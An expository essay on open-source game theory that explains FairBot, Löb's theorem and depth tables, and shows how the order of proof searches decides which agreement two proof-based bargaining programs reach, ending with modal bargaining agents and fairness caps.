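# How proof-search order selects the agreement between proof-based negotiating programs

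## Programs that reach agreement by proving things about each other

Open-source game theory studies games whose players are computer programs that can read one another's source code. Each program takes the other's source code as input and outputs an action. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) covers both software agents and institutions such as companies, which can read each other's bylaws. Some of these programs settle on a joint course of action by searching for a mathematical proof that the other side will go along with it. This works surprisingly well when only one agreement is worth reaching. When there are several, the order in which a program tries them can determine which one the programs reach.

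### The authors' game and the programs' game

The programs play a game for payoffs, and their authors play another game, in which each move is the choice of a program. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the authors' game. This is a pair of programs where neither author could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other author's program stays the same. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the same definition for contests in which language models write the programs.

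*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) observes that if a pair of plain actions is already an equilibrium of the underlying game, two programs that ignore their input and play those actions are a program equilibrium. Program equilibria are more interesting when they produce outcomes that are not equilibria of the underlying game. The usual example is mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two ordinary players end up with 1 each.

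Tennenholtz's program for this game cooperates if the other program has exactly the same text, and defects otherwise. When both authors submit it, each gets 3. An author who switches to a program with different text faces a program that defects, and gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, even though the game is played once, with no reputation at stake and no court to enforce an agreement.

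Howard and McAfee each found this program in the 1980s. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, named it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of its own copies. If one copy has an added comment or a renamed variable, the two defect against each other. According to LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two versions would not cooperate with each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call equilibria of this type "very brittle". A programmer can add a list of other acceptable texts, but only texts the programmer has thought of. LaVictoire and colleagues also object that CliqueBots can cooperate only with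 prior coordination beyond exchanging source code, because their programmers must have arranged to send the same file.

A program could instead run the other program to see what it does, but two programs that both do this run each other forever. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an exposition for mathematicians, describes a fix in which each program has a small chance of acting without simulating the other, so the chain of simulations eventually stops. Another solution is to use proofs, since one can often prove what a program will output without running it.

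### Provability and Löb's theorem

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is a formal theory of the whole numbers, with axioms for addition, multiplication and induction, plus the ordinary rules of logic. Statements about programs and proofs can also be written in PA, because both are texts and any text can be coded as a number. For example, "this program outputs C when its input is that text" can be written as a statement of arithmetic, whatever language the program is in, and so can "PA contains a proof of S". The latter is usually written □S and read as "S is provable".

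PA is sound if everything it proves is true. Mathematicians generally take this for granted, but PA itself cannot vouch for it. One might expect PA to prove, for any statement S, that if S is provable then S holds. Löb's theorem rules this out for all but the uninteresting cases:

> If PA proves "if S is provable, then S", then PA proves S.

In symbols, if PA proves □S → S, then PA proves S. PA can therefore prove its own reliability only for statements it proves anyway. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, Löb's 1955 paper answered a question from the logician Leon Henkin, who had asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. By Löb's theorem it is, although both answers look consistent. Such a sentence S is equivalent to □S, so PA proves □S → S and therefore proves S.

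The theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose PA proves □S → S, and add "not S" to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that S is not provable in PA. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because adding "not S" to PA leads to a contradiction only if PA proves S. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, so PA proves S.

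PA does not prove its own consistency, so adding its consistency as an axiom gives a stronger theory, PA+1. Adding to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent gives PA+2, and PA+n is the result of n such steps.

### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues define FairBot by a single test. It searches for a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. If there is one, it cooperates, and if there is none, it defects. Critch and colleagues write out a version in a few lines of Python, which tries every string up to a fixed length in alphabetical order and checks whether it is a valid proof. The idealised FairBot has no such limit, and its action depends only on whether a proof exists, so the order in which it runs through the strings makes no difference to it. (Versions with a limit behave the same way once the limit is large enough, by a bounded form of Löb's theorem that Critch (2016), in *Parametric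 Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, worked out.)

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which seems circular. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues give the argument in a form that does not depend on the two programs having the same text. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

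1. From the code of FairBot 1, PA proves □B → A. From the code of FairBot 2, it proves □A → B.
2. Joining these, PA proves that if A and B are both provable, then A and B both hold.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B, and PA can verify this too.
4. So PA proves that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" holds.
5. Step 4 is the premise of Löb's theorem, with "A and B" in the place of S. So PA proves "A and B".

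Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

FairBot cooperates with its own copy, even though mutual defection seemed just as self-consistent and nothing in the five steps appears to give either program a reason to trust the other. Barasz and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the form of the test, since FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Reversing the test reverses the outcome. Critch and colleagues describe a program that sounds more generous than FairBot because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. When this program plays its own copy, a proof of defection would cause defection. This can be proved in PA from the code, so by Löb's theorem a proof of defection exists, and both programs find it and defect if the limit on proof length is large enough.

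If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. It cooperates only after finding a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates, and whatever a sound theory proves is true. This holds for any opponent, even one that is hostile, obfuscated or very long. If an opponent is too complicated for PA to prove that it cooperates, FairBot defects.

FairBot also needs much less prior arrangement than CliqueBot. Two FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues show that they can search for proofs in different theories, so long as the theories share a suitable common core. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, and so forgoes the profit it could make by exploiting it, but this does not affect the safety argument. *Math for AI safety* calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept, and Barasz and colleagues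 acknowledge that perfectly reliable exchange of source code is an artificial assumption.

### The depth table

Arguments through Löb's theorem get harder to follow as programs acquire more tests. A mechanical method gives the same answers. *Fixed point theorem in the finite and infinite case*, a post on the Alignment Forum, sets it out as an algorithm that fills in a table, here called a depth table, one row at a time. The rows carry the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and one rule governs every claim about provability:

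> "S is provable" is true in row d exactly when S is true in every row with a number lower than d.

Row 0 has no lower rows, so every claim of the form "S is provable" is true there. This is correct because row 0 represents the case where PA is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything. Row 1 represents the case where PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. In general, row d represents the case where PA+d is the first inconsistent theory in the sequence PA, PA+1, PA+2, and so on. If PA is sound, all these theories are consistent, so no single row describes what the programs actually do. Their actual behaviour is given by the value at which the table settles as the row number grows.

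For programs whose actions depend on only finitely many such claims, it always does settle. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* gives the reason. Once S fails in some row, "S is provable" is false in every later row, so its value can change at most once, from true to false. A program that combines finitely many such claims can therefore change its action only finitely often.

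Here is FairBot against FairBot.

| Row | Is it provable that the opponent cooperates? | FairBot 1 | FairBot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes (no lower rows) | C | C |
| 1 | Yes (C in row 0) | C | C |
| 2 | Yes (C in rows 0 and 1) | C | C |
| 3 and on | Yes | C | C |

Both programs cooperate at row 0 by default, and they cooperate at each later row because they cooperated in the rows before it. The table settles on C for both programs, which matches the result of the five-step proof. The outcome is different against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

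| Row | Is it provable that DefectBot cooperates? | FairBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes (no lower rows) | C | D |
| 1 | No (D in row 0) | D | D |
| 2 and on | No | D | D |

FairBot's entry at row 0 is C, but it settles on D, and D is what it does.

Because of the C in row 0, where FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, the claim "PA proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot" is false in every row from 1 on. So PA does not prove that FairBot defects, although FairBot does defect. To prove it, PA would have to show that there is no proof of DefectBot cooperating, which amounts to proving its own consistency. PA+1 has that consistency as an axiom and does prove that FairBot defects. The table handles stronger theories by leaving out early rows. "S is provable in PA+n" is true in row d when S is true in every row from n up to d − 1. Rows 0 to n − 1 are left out because the added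 axioms contradict the suppositions behind them. For PA+1, this removes the C in row 0 and leaves only D's.

Barasz and colleagues use this difference in PrudentBot, a program that cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and its own copies but defects against CooperateBot. If both searches used plain PA, it would no longer cooperate with its own copies.

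Two results from the 1970s, described in encyclopedia.com's article *Provability Logic*, justify reading facts about proofs off a table. Krister Segerberg showed in 1971 that structures of this general kind capture exactly the theorems of a certain modal logic, and Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that the same logic captures everything PA can express in modal terms about its own provability. Boolos's chapter *On GL* treats the sentences without variables to which a single column of rows applies. *A primer on provability logic* explains that when every reference to an action sits inside a claim about provability, the circular definitions of two programs have exactly one solution. Two given programs therefore have one depth table and one outcome, which their programmers can influence only through what they write.

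### Three possible agreements

The Prisoner's Dilemma makes the method look better than it is, because mutual cooperation is the only agreement worth proving in that game. A small bargaining game with three possible agreements is a harder test. Two programs, X and Y, each output the name of an agreement, P, Q or R, or output nothing. If both output the same name, that agreement takes effect. Otherwise there is no agreement, which is outcome O.

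| Outcome | Payoff to X | Payoff to Y |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 3 |
| R | 2 | 2 |
| O (no agreement) | 0 | 0 |

X does best under P, and Y does best under Q. There is little reason to choose R, since P gives X more without making Y worse off, and Q gives Y more without making X worse off. But R is much better than O.

FairBot is easy to adapt to negotiation. A FairBot for P outputs P if PA proves that the other program outputs P, and otherwise outputs nothing. If both sides submit one, the five-step proof still works with "outputs P" in place of "cooperates", so the programs reach P with certainty and without risk. In the same way, two FairBots for Q reach Q, and two for R reach R.

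Now let X's author submit the FairBot for P and Y's author the FairBot for Q.

| Row | X (searches for P) | Y (searches for Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | P | Q |
| 1 | nothing | nothing |
| 2 and on | nothing | nothing |

At row 0 every search succeeds, so X outputs P and Y outputs Q. From row 1 on, X's search fails because Y did not output P in row 0, and Y's search fails because X did not output Q. The table settles on O. Neither program has malfunctioned or exploited the other, but both sides get 0, when even the worst available agreement would have given each of them 2.

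Program equilibrium does not help to choose among the agreements. Two FairBots for P are an equilibrium, because X already has its best payoff and Y's author cannot do better than 2 against a program that outputs P or nothing. Two FairBots for Q are an equilibrium by the same argument with the roles exchanged. Two FairBots for R are also an equilibrium, since nobody can get more than 2 against a program that will output only R. So are two programs that never output anything, because changing only one of them cannot produce an agreement. This abundance is to be expected, because Tennenholtz proved in general that the payoffs available in program equilibria are exactly those that are feasible and give each player at least the threat point, the level to which the other players can hold that player down. In the bargaining game, either side can hold the other to 0 by refusing everything, and no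 outcome gives either side less than 0, so the threat-point condition excludes nothing.

Game theorists use the term "equilibrium selection" for whatever decides which of several possible equilibria the players reach. Barasz and colleagues list it among their open problems. They write that the natural analogues of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between them into "a coordination or bargaining game" and give no insight into how to resolve it. The tables above fit this description. Proof solves the problem of trust, in that neither program will commit to P while the other chooses something else, but it does not explain why they agree on P rather than Q.

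The payoffs alone cannot select P or Q, because the two agreements are mirror images: exchanging the players' names turns P into Q. A fixed rule that looked only at the payoffs and treated the players alike could not pick P, since the same rule would have to pick Q in the relabelled game. The only agreement it could pick is R, which is wasteful. To reach P or Q, the two sides need a convention, meaning something they share beforehand that the payoffs do not fix. It might be a habit of favouring whichever player comes first in the alphabet, a published standard, or a message between the programmers the week before. CliqueBot needs a very demanding convention, because the two program files must match character for character. FairBot removes that requirement and needs almost no convention in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the bargaining game the programmers still need one for which letter they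 write into the search.

A program can search for a proof of agreement on P and a proof of agreement on Q, and accept whichever it finds. But it runs one search before the other, and its author has to decide which goes first.

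## How the order of candidates decides which agreement is proved

A program that is willing to accept several agreements can keep them in a list and look for a proof of each in turn. The agreements on the list are its candidates, and the list itself is its candidate list. In outline, the program runs this loop:

```
for each candidate c in my list, in order:
    if PA proves that the other program outputs c:
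        output c and stop
output nothing
```

Each pass through the loop is a stage, so the program tests its first candidate at stage 1, its second at stage 2, and so on. The last line is the default action, which the program takes when every search fails. In the bargaining game, the default leads to outcome O. A program with a single candidate on its list is the FairBot for that candidate.

A program with a longer list is no less safe than FairBot, because it still outputs an agreement only after proving that the other program outputs the same one. Two such programs therefore either output the same agreement or both output nothing. Their lists determine whether they reach an agreement, and which one.

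The loop assumes that each search ends. A search through all possible proofs runs forever if it finds nothing, so an ordinary computer might never reach the second candidate. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an encyclopedia-style introduction to programs of this type, therefore gives them a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a computation ever stops. With the oracle, every search returns a yes or no.

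The order of the list enters through logic, and speed has nothing to do with it. In *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, a program with more than two actions consists of one formula for each action, with a guarantee that exactly one of the formulas is true. For the list (P, Q), the formulas are:

- Output P if PA proves that the other program outputs P.
- Output Q if PA proves that the other program outputs Q and does not prove that it outputs P.
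- Output nothing if PA proves neither.

Changing the list to (Q, P) only moves the clause about not proving something from Q to P. So putting a candidate second adds the condition that the first search fails. The outcomes below follow from that condition by the depth-table rule. These derivations can be checked by hand, but they are not published theorems.

### Every search in PA

If both programs have the list (P, Q), both output P in row 0, where every search succeeds. Their searches for P then succeed in each later row because both output P in every earlier row. The programs agree on P and never search for Q. If both have the list (Q, P), they agree on Q in the same way. Reversing the shared list moves one unit of payoff from X to Y, although both programs would accept the same two agreements in either case.

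Now give X the list (P, Q) and Y the list (Q, P).

| Row | X, list (P, Q) | Y, list (Q, P) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | P | Q |
| 1 | Q | P |
| 2 and on | nothing | nothing |

In row 1, the searches depend only on row 0. Y output Q there, so X's search for P fails, its search for Q succeeds, and X outputs Q. Y's search for Q fails and its search for P succeeds, so Y outputs P. In row 2, a search succeeds only if the other program gave the same output in both earlier rows. Both programs changed their output in row 1, so every search fails and they settle on O. Although both programs would accept either P or Q, they do no better than a FairBot for P facing a FairBot for Q.

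The programs also fail when only one of them has to give way, so the failure does not depend on both giving way at the same moment. Suppose X still has the list (P, Q), while Y's author insists on Q and submits the list (Q).

| Row | X, list (P, Q) | Y, list (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | P | Q |
| 1 | Q | nothing |
| 2 and on | nothing | nothing |

Q is acceptable to both programs and is their only common candidate, but they still end at O. To output Q, Y needs a proof in PA that X outputs Q. X outputs Q only if its search for P fails, so the proof would have to show that PA does not prove "Y outputs P". As with FairBot against DefectBot, this would amount to PA proving its own consistency, which it cannot do. Y therefore finds no proof and outputs nothing, so X's search for Q fails too.

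X's first search fails because Y's code never outputs P. Anyone reading the two programs can see this, but Y has to prove it inside PA.

The method that Arbital describes for evaluating a match gives the same answer by algebra. One substitutes each program's definition into the other's until a statement is defined only in terms of itself, and then solves for it. Let B be the statement "X outputs Q". PA proves that Y never outputs P, so X's first search succeeds exactly if PA is inconsistent. Hence B is equivalent to "PA is consistent, and PA proves that Y outputs Q". Y outputs Q exactly if PA proves B. Substituting gives

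> B ↔ (PA is consistent) ∧ □□B

In the solution, X outputs Q exactly when PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and Y outputs Q exactly when PA is inconsistent. These conditions correspond to row 1 for X and row 0 for Y, the rows where Q appears in the table. If PA is sound, both conditions are false, so neither program outputs Q.

Two programs that use only PA to test their lists agree exactly when their lists begin with the same entry. PA can prove a statement only if it holds in every row, including row 0, where each program outputs its first candidate. PA can therefore never prove that such a program outputs anything else.

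Later entries are still useful against a simpler partner. If Y outputs Q unconditionally, with no searches, then X with the list (P, Q) outputs Q from row 1 on. X can fall back on Q, but a partner that searches for a PA proof of this will not find one.

Critch and colleagues ran into the same obstacle in programs with limits on proof length. One of their open problems pairs FairBot with a generous program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. They conjecture that FairBot defects and the generous program cooperates. For unlimited searches, the depth table gives this result. In row 0, FairBot cooperates and the generous program defects. From row 1 on, FairBot defects because the generous program defects in row 0, and the generous program cooperates because FairBot's cooperation in row 0 rules out any proof in PA that FairBot defects. The question is still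 open for limited searches. Critch and colleagues write that they would need a way to reason about one program's search running out when the other program cannot prove that it does.

Another of their open problems concerns a program that tries candidate agreements in order. They extend the Prisoner's Dilemma with a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting than defection and does more harm. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection 1 and mutual encroachment 0, while a player who encroaches on a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with −2. Their CDEBot, which they describe only loosely, first looks for a proof of mutual cooperation, then for a proof of mutual defection, and encroaches if both searches fail. The problem is to build a version with limited searches that reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot and mutual defection with EUPOD, a program that defects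 if it finds a proof that its opponent defects and otherwise encroaches. They say this is difficult because the second search has to depend on the failure of the first, and they do not see how to apply the bounded form of Löb's theorem to that.

With unlimited searches in PA, no program that examines its opponent only through provability claims can reach the desired outcome with both FairBot and EUPOD. Every such claim is true in row 0, so the program takes the same action there against every opponent. FairBot cooperates only if that action is cooperation, and EUPOD defects only if it is defection. This does not settle the open problem, because a real CDEBot could limit its proof lengths or inspect its partner's text directly. The argument does suggest having EUPOD search in PA+1 instead. A CDEBot that made its first search in PA and its second in PA+1 would then reach the desired outcome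 with both partners.

### A stronger theory at each stage

The general version of this remedy is to let the search at stage N use PA+N, so that each stage uses a theory that can prove the earlier theories consistent. (The device was first proposed for bargaining programs that share an order over outcomes.) The loop becomes:

```
for N = 1, 2, 3, ... up to the last stage of my list:
    if my list has a candidate c at stage N
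       and PA+N proves that the other program outputs c:
        output c and stop
output nothing
```

A list may now have empty stages, each written as a dash. In the depth table, a search at stage N looks back only as far as row N. It therefore succeeds automatically in every row through row N and can first fail in row N+1.

In the case that failed before, X has the list (P, Q) and Y accepts only Q. Y now tests Q at stage 2 and leaves stage 1 empty.

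| Row | X, list (P, Q) | Y, list (–, Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | P | Q |
| 1 | P | Q |
| 2 | Q | Q |
| 3 and on | Q | Q |

In row 2, X's search for P fails because Y output Q in row 1. X's search for Q still succeeds automatically, so X outputs Q. Both programs now output Q, and from row 3 on each search for Q succeeds because of the rows since row 2. They agree on Q, and Y gets 3 while X gets 2. The same result can be proved directly, without the table:

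1. From Y's code, PA proves that Y never outputs P.
2. If PA+1 proved that Y outputs P, PA+1 would therefore be inconsistent. PA+2 has the consistency of PA+1 as an axiom, so PA+2 proves that X's first search fails.
3. With the first search out of the way, PA+2 proves that X outputs Q if "Y outputs Q" is provable in PA+2. From Y's code, it also proves that Y outputs Q if "X outputs Q" is provable in PA+2.
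4. This is the circle between two FairBots, with PA+2 in place of PA. Barasz and colleagues state Löb's theorem for any formal system that includes PA, so it applies here, and PA+2 proves that both programs output Q.

The agreement depends on the empty stage at the start of Y's list, even though Y tests nothing there. If Y tested Q at stage 1 instead, it would have to prove in PA+1 that X's search in PA+1 fails, and PA+1 cannot prove this, just as PA cannot prove its own consistency. The table would then have P and Q in rows 0 and 1, Q and nothing in row 2, and nothing for both programs from row 3 on.

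Stronger theories do not help the lists (P, Q) and (Q, P) either. In rows 0 and 1, the first program outputs P and the second outputs Q. They swap outputs in row 2 and output nothing from row 3 on. Each program can now get past its partner's failed first search, but at stage 2 it looks for the candidate that its partner has just abandoned.

### The first stage where the lists coincide

For lists without empty stages, one rule covers all these cases:

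The programs agree on the candidate at the first stage where their two lists have the same entry. If there is no such stage, both take the default.

The proof goes down the table row by row. In row 1, both programs output their first candidates because the searches at stage 1 succeed automatically. Suppose that in some row d, all earlier searches have failed and both programs output their d-th candidates. If these candidates differ, each program's search at stage d fails from row d+1 on, because the other program output something else in row d. The searches at stage d+1 still succeed automatically in row d+1, so both programs output their next candidates there. Each program therefore moves down its list one candidate per row as long as the two programs' candidates differ.

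At the first stage K where the lists have the same entry, both programs output that entry in row K. The searches before stage K have failed by then, and a search that fails in one row fails in every later row. The search at stage K succeeds in row K+1 because of row K, in row K+2 because of rows K and K+1, and so on. Both programs therefore output the shared candidate in every row from K on. If the lists never have the same entry at the same stage, each program reaches the end of its list and outputs nothing from then on. An empty output matches no candidate, so it cannot make any of the other program's remaining searches succeed.

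In the bargaining game, suppose X lists the agreements as (P, Q, R) and Y lists them as (Q, P, R). Each author has put the agreement best for their own side first and R last.

| Row | X, list (P, Q, R) | Y, list (Q, P, R) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | P | Q |
| 2 | Q | P |
| 3 and on | R | R |

The programs agree on R, and each side gets 2. Both would also have accepted P and Q, but R is the only agreement in the same position on both lists. If every search had been in PA, the same two lists would have led to O, so the stronger theories are worth 2 to each side here.

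The next table keeps X's list at (P, Q, R) and goes through every order that Y's author could choose.

| Y's list | Every search in PA | Stage N in PA+N |
|---|---|---|
| (P, Q, R) | P | P |
| (P, R, Q) | P | P |
| (R, Q, P) | O | Q |
| (Q, P, R) | O | R |
| (Q, R, P) | O | O |
| (R, P, Q) | O | O |

Y gets its favourite agreement, Q, only if its list begins with R and puts Q second. So where a program lists a candidate need not reflect how much its author wants it, and an author who can guess the other list has a reason to order their own to fit. The last two rows are the worst for both sides. Both programs accept all three agreements, but no agreement has the same position in both lists, so the result is O.

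If each author chose an order at random, the programs would agree one time in three with every search in PA, and two times in three with the stronger theories. The gap widens for longer lists. With n candidates, the chance that two random lists begin with the same entry is 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, while the chance that they have the same entry at some stage approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The stronger theories make later candidates usable, but programs with long random lists would still default more than a third of the time.

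When a program leaves a stage empty, it outputs its next candidate in the corresponding row, because the search for that candidate is still succeeding automatically. Suppose X has the list (P, Q, R) and Y has (–, P, R). The lists match only at stage 3, where both have R, but the programs agree on P because both output it in row 1. Once two programs of this kind output the same agreement in a row, they do so in every later row. If Y had a dummy candidate that X never outputs in place of the empty stage, the programs would have agreed on R instead, and X would have lost one unit.

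An empty stage can make the programs agree earlier in this way, but it cannot prevent an agreement. Until the outputs match, every search at a stage below the current row has failed, so if both lists have the same candidate at stage K, the outputs still match by row K.

All of this assumes that the two programs number their stages from the same starting point. Barasz and colleagues give the example of WaitFairBot, which starts late. It defects in every row of the depth table up to a built-in row K, and after that it cooperates only if its opponent has cooperated in every row since row K. They report that any program of their general type that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough, because WaitFairBot behaves exactly like DefectBot until row K, and by then its opponent has settled on defection.

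The same thing happens in the bargaining game. A program with three candidates has run through its list by row 4 if its partner has output nothing up to then. If the partner only becomes willing to accept P at row 10, the program outputs nothing by that point, and the result is O. A longer list would help against that partner, but not against one that waits even longer.

### Candidates that share an action

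In the bargaining game, each program outputs the name of a whole agreement, so the output Q identifies only agreement Q. In most games, a program outputs only its own action. A candidate is then a pair of actions, one for X and one for Y, so the same action can belong to more than one candidate.

A natural statement to test in such games is the conditional "if I do my part, the other program does its part". Critch and colleagues study a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, called CIMCIC, that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. They prove that two copies of CIMCIC cooperate with each other when the limit on proof length is large enough, even though it might seem that they would be stuck, each prepared to cooperate if the other will. They prove that CIMCIC and FairBot cooperate with each other too. CIMCIC is also as safe as FairBot, because when it cooperates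 it has proved the conditional and met its condition, so its opponent cooperates as well.

With several candidates, however, the conditional test can give the wrong result. Suppose X acts for a supplier and outputs a delivery day, while Y acts for a buyer and outputs a price. X's possible actions are x1 (Monday), x2 (Tuesday) and x3 (Friday), and Y's are y1 (a price of 100) and y3 (a price of 80). X tries (x1, y1) and then (x3, y3). Y tries (x2, y1) and then (x3, y3). The lists differ at stage 1 and match at stage 2, so the rule predicts delivery on Friday at a price of 80, which differs from the result in the depth table.

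| Row | X outputs | Y outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | x1 (Monday) | y1 (100) |
| 2 | x1 (Monday) | y3 (80) |
| 3 | x3 (Friday) | nothing |
| 4 and on | nothing | nothing |

The problem starts in row 2, where Y moves to its second candidate while X stays on its first. X's first test is "if X outputs x1, then Y outputs y1", which is true in row 1. Y was offering 100 for delivery on Tuesday, but X's test checks only the price, so X outputs Monday again. Y's first test is "if Y outputs y1, then X outputs x2", which is false in row 1 because X output Monday, so Y tries its second candidate and outputs 80.

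In row 3, X's first test fails because Y's price was 80 in row 2. X's second test, "if X outputs x3, then Y outputs y3", succeeds because X did not output x3 in row 2, and a conditional with a false condition counts as true. X moves to Friday, but Y has already dropped Friday, because X was still at Monday in row 2 when Y offered 80. In row 4, X's second test also fails because Y output nothing in row 3. Both programs end in default, although they had the same candidate at the same stage.

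The remedy is to require that each action belong to only one candidate across both lists. This is called the injectivity condition because an injective function never gives two inputs the same output. Under this condition, two different candidates at the same stage differ in both X's part and Y's part. When the programs try them, neither program does the part the other is testing for, so both tests fail in the same row. The programs then move on together, and the proof of the rule works as before.

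In the example, Y would only need to offer a price of 100.01 for delivery on Tuesday and keep 100 for Monday. X's first test would then fail in row 2, and both programs would switch to Friday delivery at a price of 80 and stay there.

The programs still miss the agreement when their tests are unconditional. If X searches for a proof that Y outputs y1, and Y searches for a proof that X outputs x2, the table is exactly the same. Both forms of the test check only the other program's action, and when two candidates share an action, that action does not show which of them the other program is trying.

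## Bargaining programs that share an order over outcomes

Two programs can list the same agreements and still fail to reach one, because their programmers ordered the lists separately. If both programmers use one shared order of outcomes, each only has to decide which outcomes to accept. Patrick LaVictoire designed programs this way and called them modal bargaining agents, "modal" because they examine each other only through claims about provability. His design combines Eliezer Yudkowsky's rule for accepting outcomes with Benja Fallenstein's method for synchronizing the two searches. Whether the shared order affects the result depends on what each programmer considers fair.

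### The trouble with fallback offers

LaVictoire observes that proof can turn many games into pure bargaining, since a program can safely offer any deal that both sides prefer to the default. The programmers still have to choose among the deals on the Pareto frontier, where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. In the bargaining game, these deals are P and Q.

An author who insists on P risks ending at O, and can reduce that risk by adding Q as a fallback, to be tried after P. But once Y's author knows or guesses that X's list is (P, Q), the best reply is a program that accepts only Q, at stage 2. The programs then agree on Q, and X's preference for P has no effect.

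Longer lists make this worse. Suppose the two sides are dividing ten units, and X's list starts with nine units for X and one for Y, then shifts one unit at a time to Y until X gets one and Y gets nine. A program that accepts only the last of these nine deals will get it. X's author meant that deal as a last resort, but every well-informed opponent will demand it.

Yudkowsky, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, makes the same point with a Prisoner's Dilemma played for four rounds. Mutual cooperation throughout gives each side 12, and mutual defection throughout gives each 8. One side might offer to cooperate in only three rounds while the other cooperates in all four, which gives the first side 14 and the other 9. Although 9 is better than 8 and the outcome is on the Pareto frontier, a program that accepts it gives everyone who can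 read its code a reason to offer nothing better.

### A cap on the other side's payoff

A program needs a standard of fairness to decide which deals to accept. LaVictoire's first choice is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the default. This choice doesn't depend on the arbitrary units in which each player's utility is measured, because doubling all of one side's payoffs doubles every product and leaves the winner unchanged. In the bargaining game, however, P and Q tie with a product of 6, while R has 4. Tossing a shared coin between P and Q would give each side an expected 2.5, for a product of 6.25, but the game as defined has no coin. Even where the Nash solution gives a single answer, two programmers may sincerely disagree about what is fair, because theorists have proposed other definitions.

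Splitting the difference between their views would reward exaggeration. If each program settled halfway between the two claims, an author who thought an equal division of ten units was fair could claim seven and raise the midpoint from five to six.

Yudkowsky assumes that each side already has some idea of the fair outcome and asks how it should treat a side with a different idea. His principle is that a side should accept less than it considers fair only if the other side also gets less than it would under the fair bargain. Suppose that in the four-round game the first side thinks (12, 12) is fair and the second thinks (11, 13) is. The first side should refuse (11, 13), because accepting it would reward the second for its view. It can accept (10, 11), which both sides consider unfair, because the second side then gets 11 instead of 12 and gains nothing by holding out. Both sides still do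 better than the 8 they would each get from permanent defection.

Modal bargaining agents use a simplified version of this principle:

> Accept any outcome that gives the opponent no more than it would get at the point I think fair.

The rule caps only the opponent's payoff. Stuart Armstrong proposed the corresponding solution in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, in which each side gets the amount that the other side considers fair for it. In the four-round example, this is (11, 12), if the sides can arrange it.

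Now suppose X's author thinks P is fair and Y's author thinks Q is fair. Y gets 2 under P, so X's program accepts P, R and O and rejects Q, which would give Y 3. X gets 2 under Q, so Y's program accepts Q, R and O and rejects P. The only outcomes that both programs accept are R and O.

The cap protects X against every opponent, even one whose author has studied X's code. X's program never outputs an agreement above the cap, so Y can get 2 at most. X's author can now safely list R as a fallback, because an opponent that holds out for R gets no more than it would have under P.

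In games with more than two players, each program rejects any outcome that gives another player more than its author's fair point would. When every author's idea of fairness favours their own side, each player ends up with the smallest amount that any of the others considers fair for it.

Later work on bargaining between programs that read each other gives some independent support for treating R as a minimum, though it does not help the programs do better than R. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) defines a point, abbreviated PMM, as the best one from which each player could move to its own favourite outcome without lowering the other's payoff. In the bargaining game this point is R, since moving from R to P leaves Y at 2 and moving from R to Q leaves X at 2. The post argues that, under its assumptions about what the players believe, they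 will do at least as well as at the PMM, and that no higher guarantee holds for all such beliefs.

### The grid and its levels

If lotteries are possible, there are infinitely many outcomes between the default and the Pareto frontier, and a program can test only finitely many. LaVictoire therefore uses a grid to choose the candidates. On a graph of X's payoff against Y's, the grid consists of a vertical and a horizontal line through each pure outcome (one that involves no lottery) on the frontier. The candidates are the default and the points where these lines cross inside the region the players can reach.

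The bargaining game already has this form. In a game with only P, Q and O, where the programs can use shared lotteries, the vertical lines are at 2 and 3, and so are the horizontal lines. They cross at (3, 2), which is P, at (2, 3), which is Q, at (2, 2), which is R, and at (3, 3), which no lottery reaches. The players could produce R by choosing P two times in five, Q two times in five and no agreement one time in five. So R is the corner where the two authors' caps meet, and it wastes as much as throwing away one negotiation in five.

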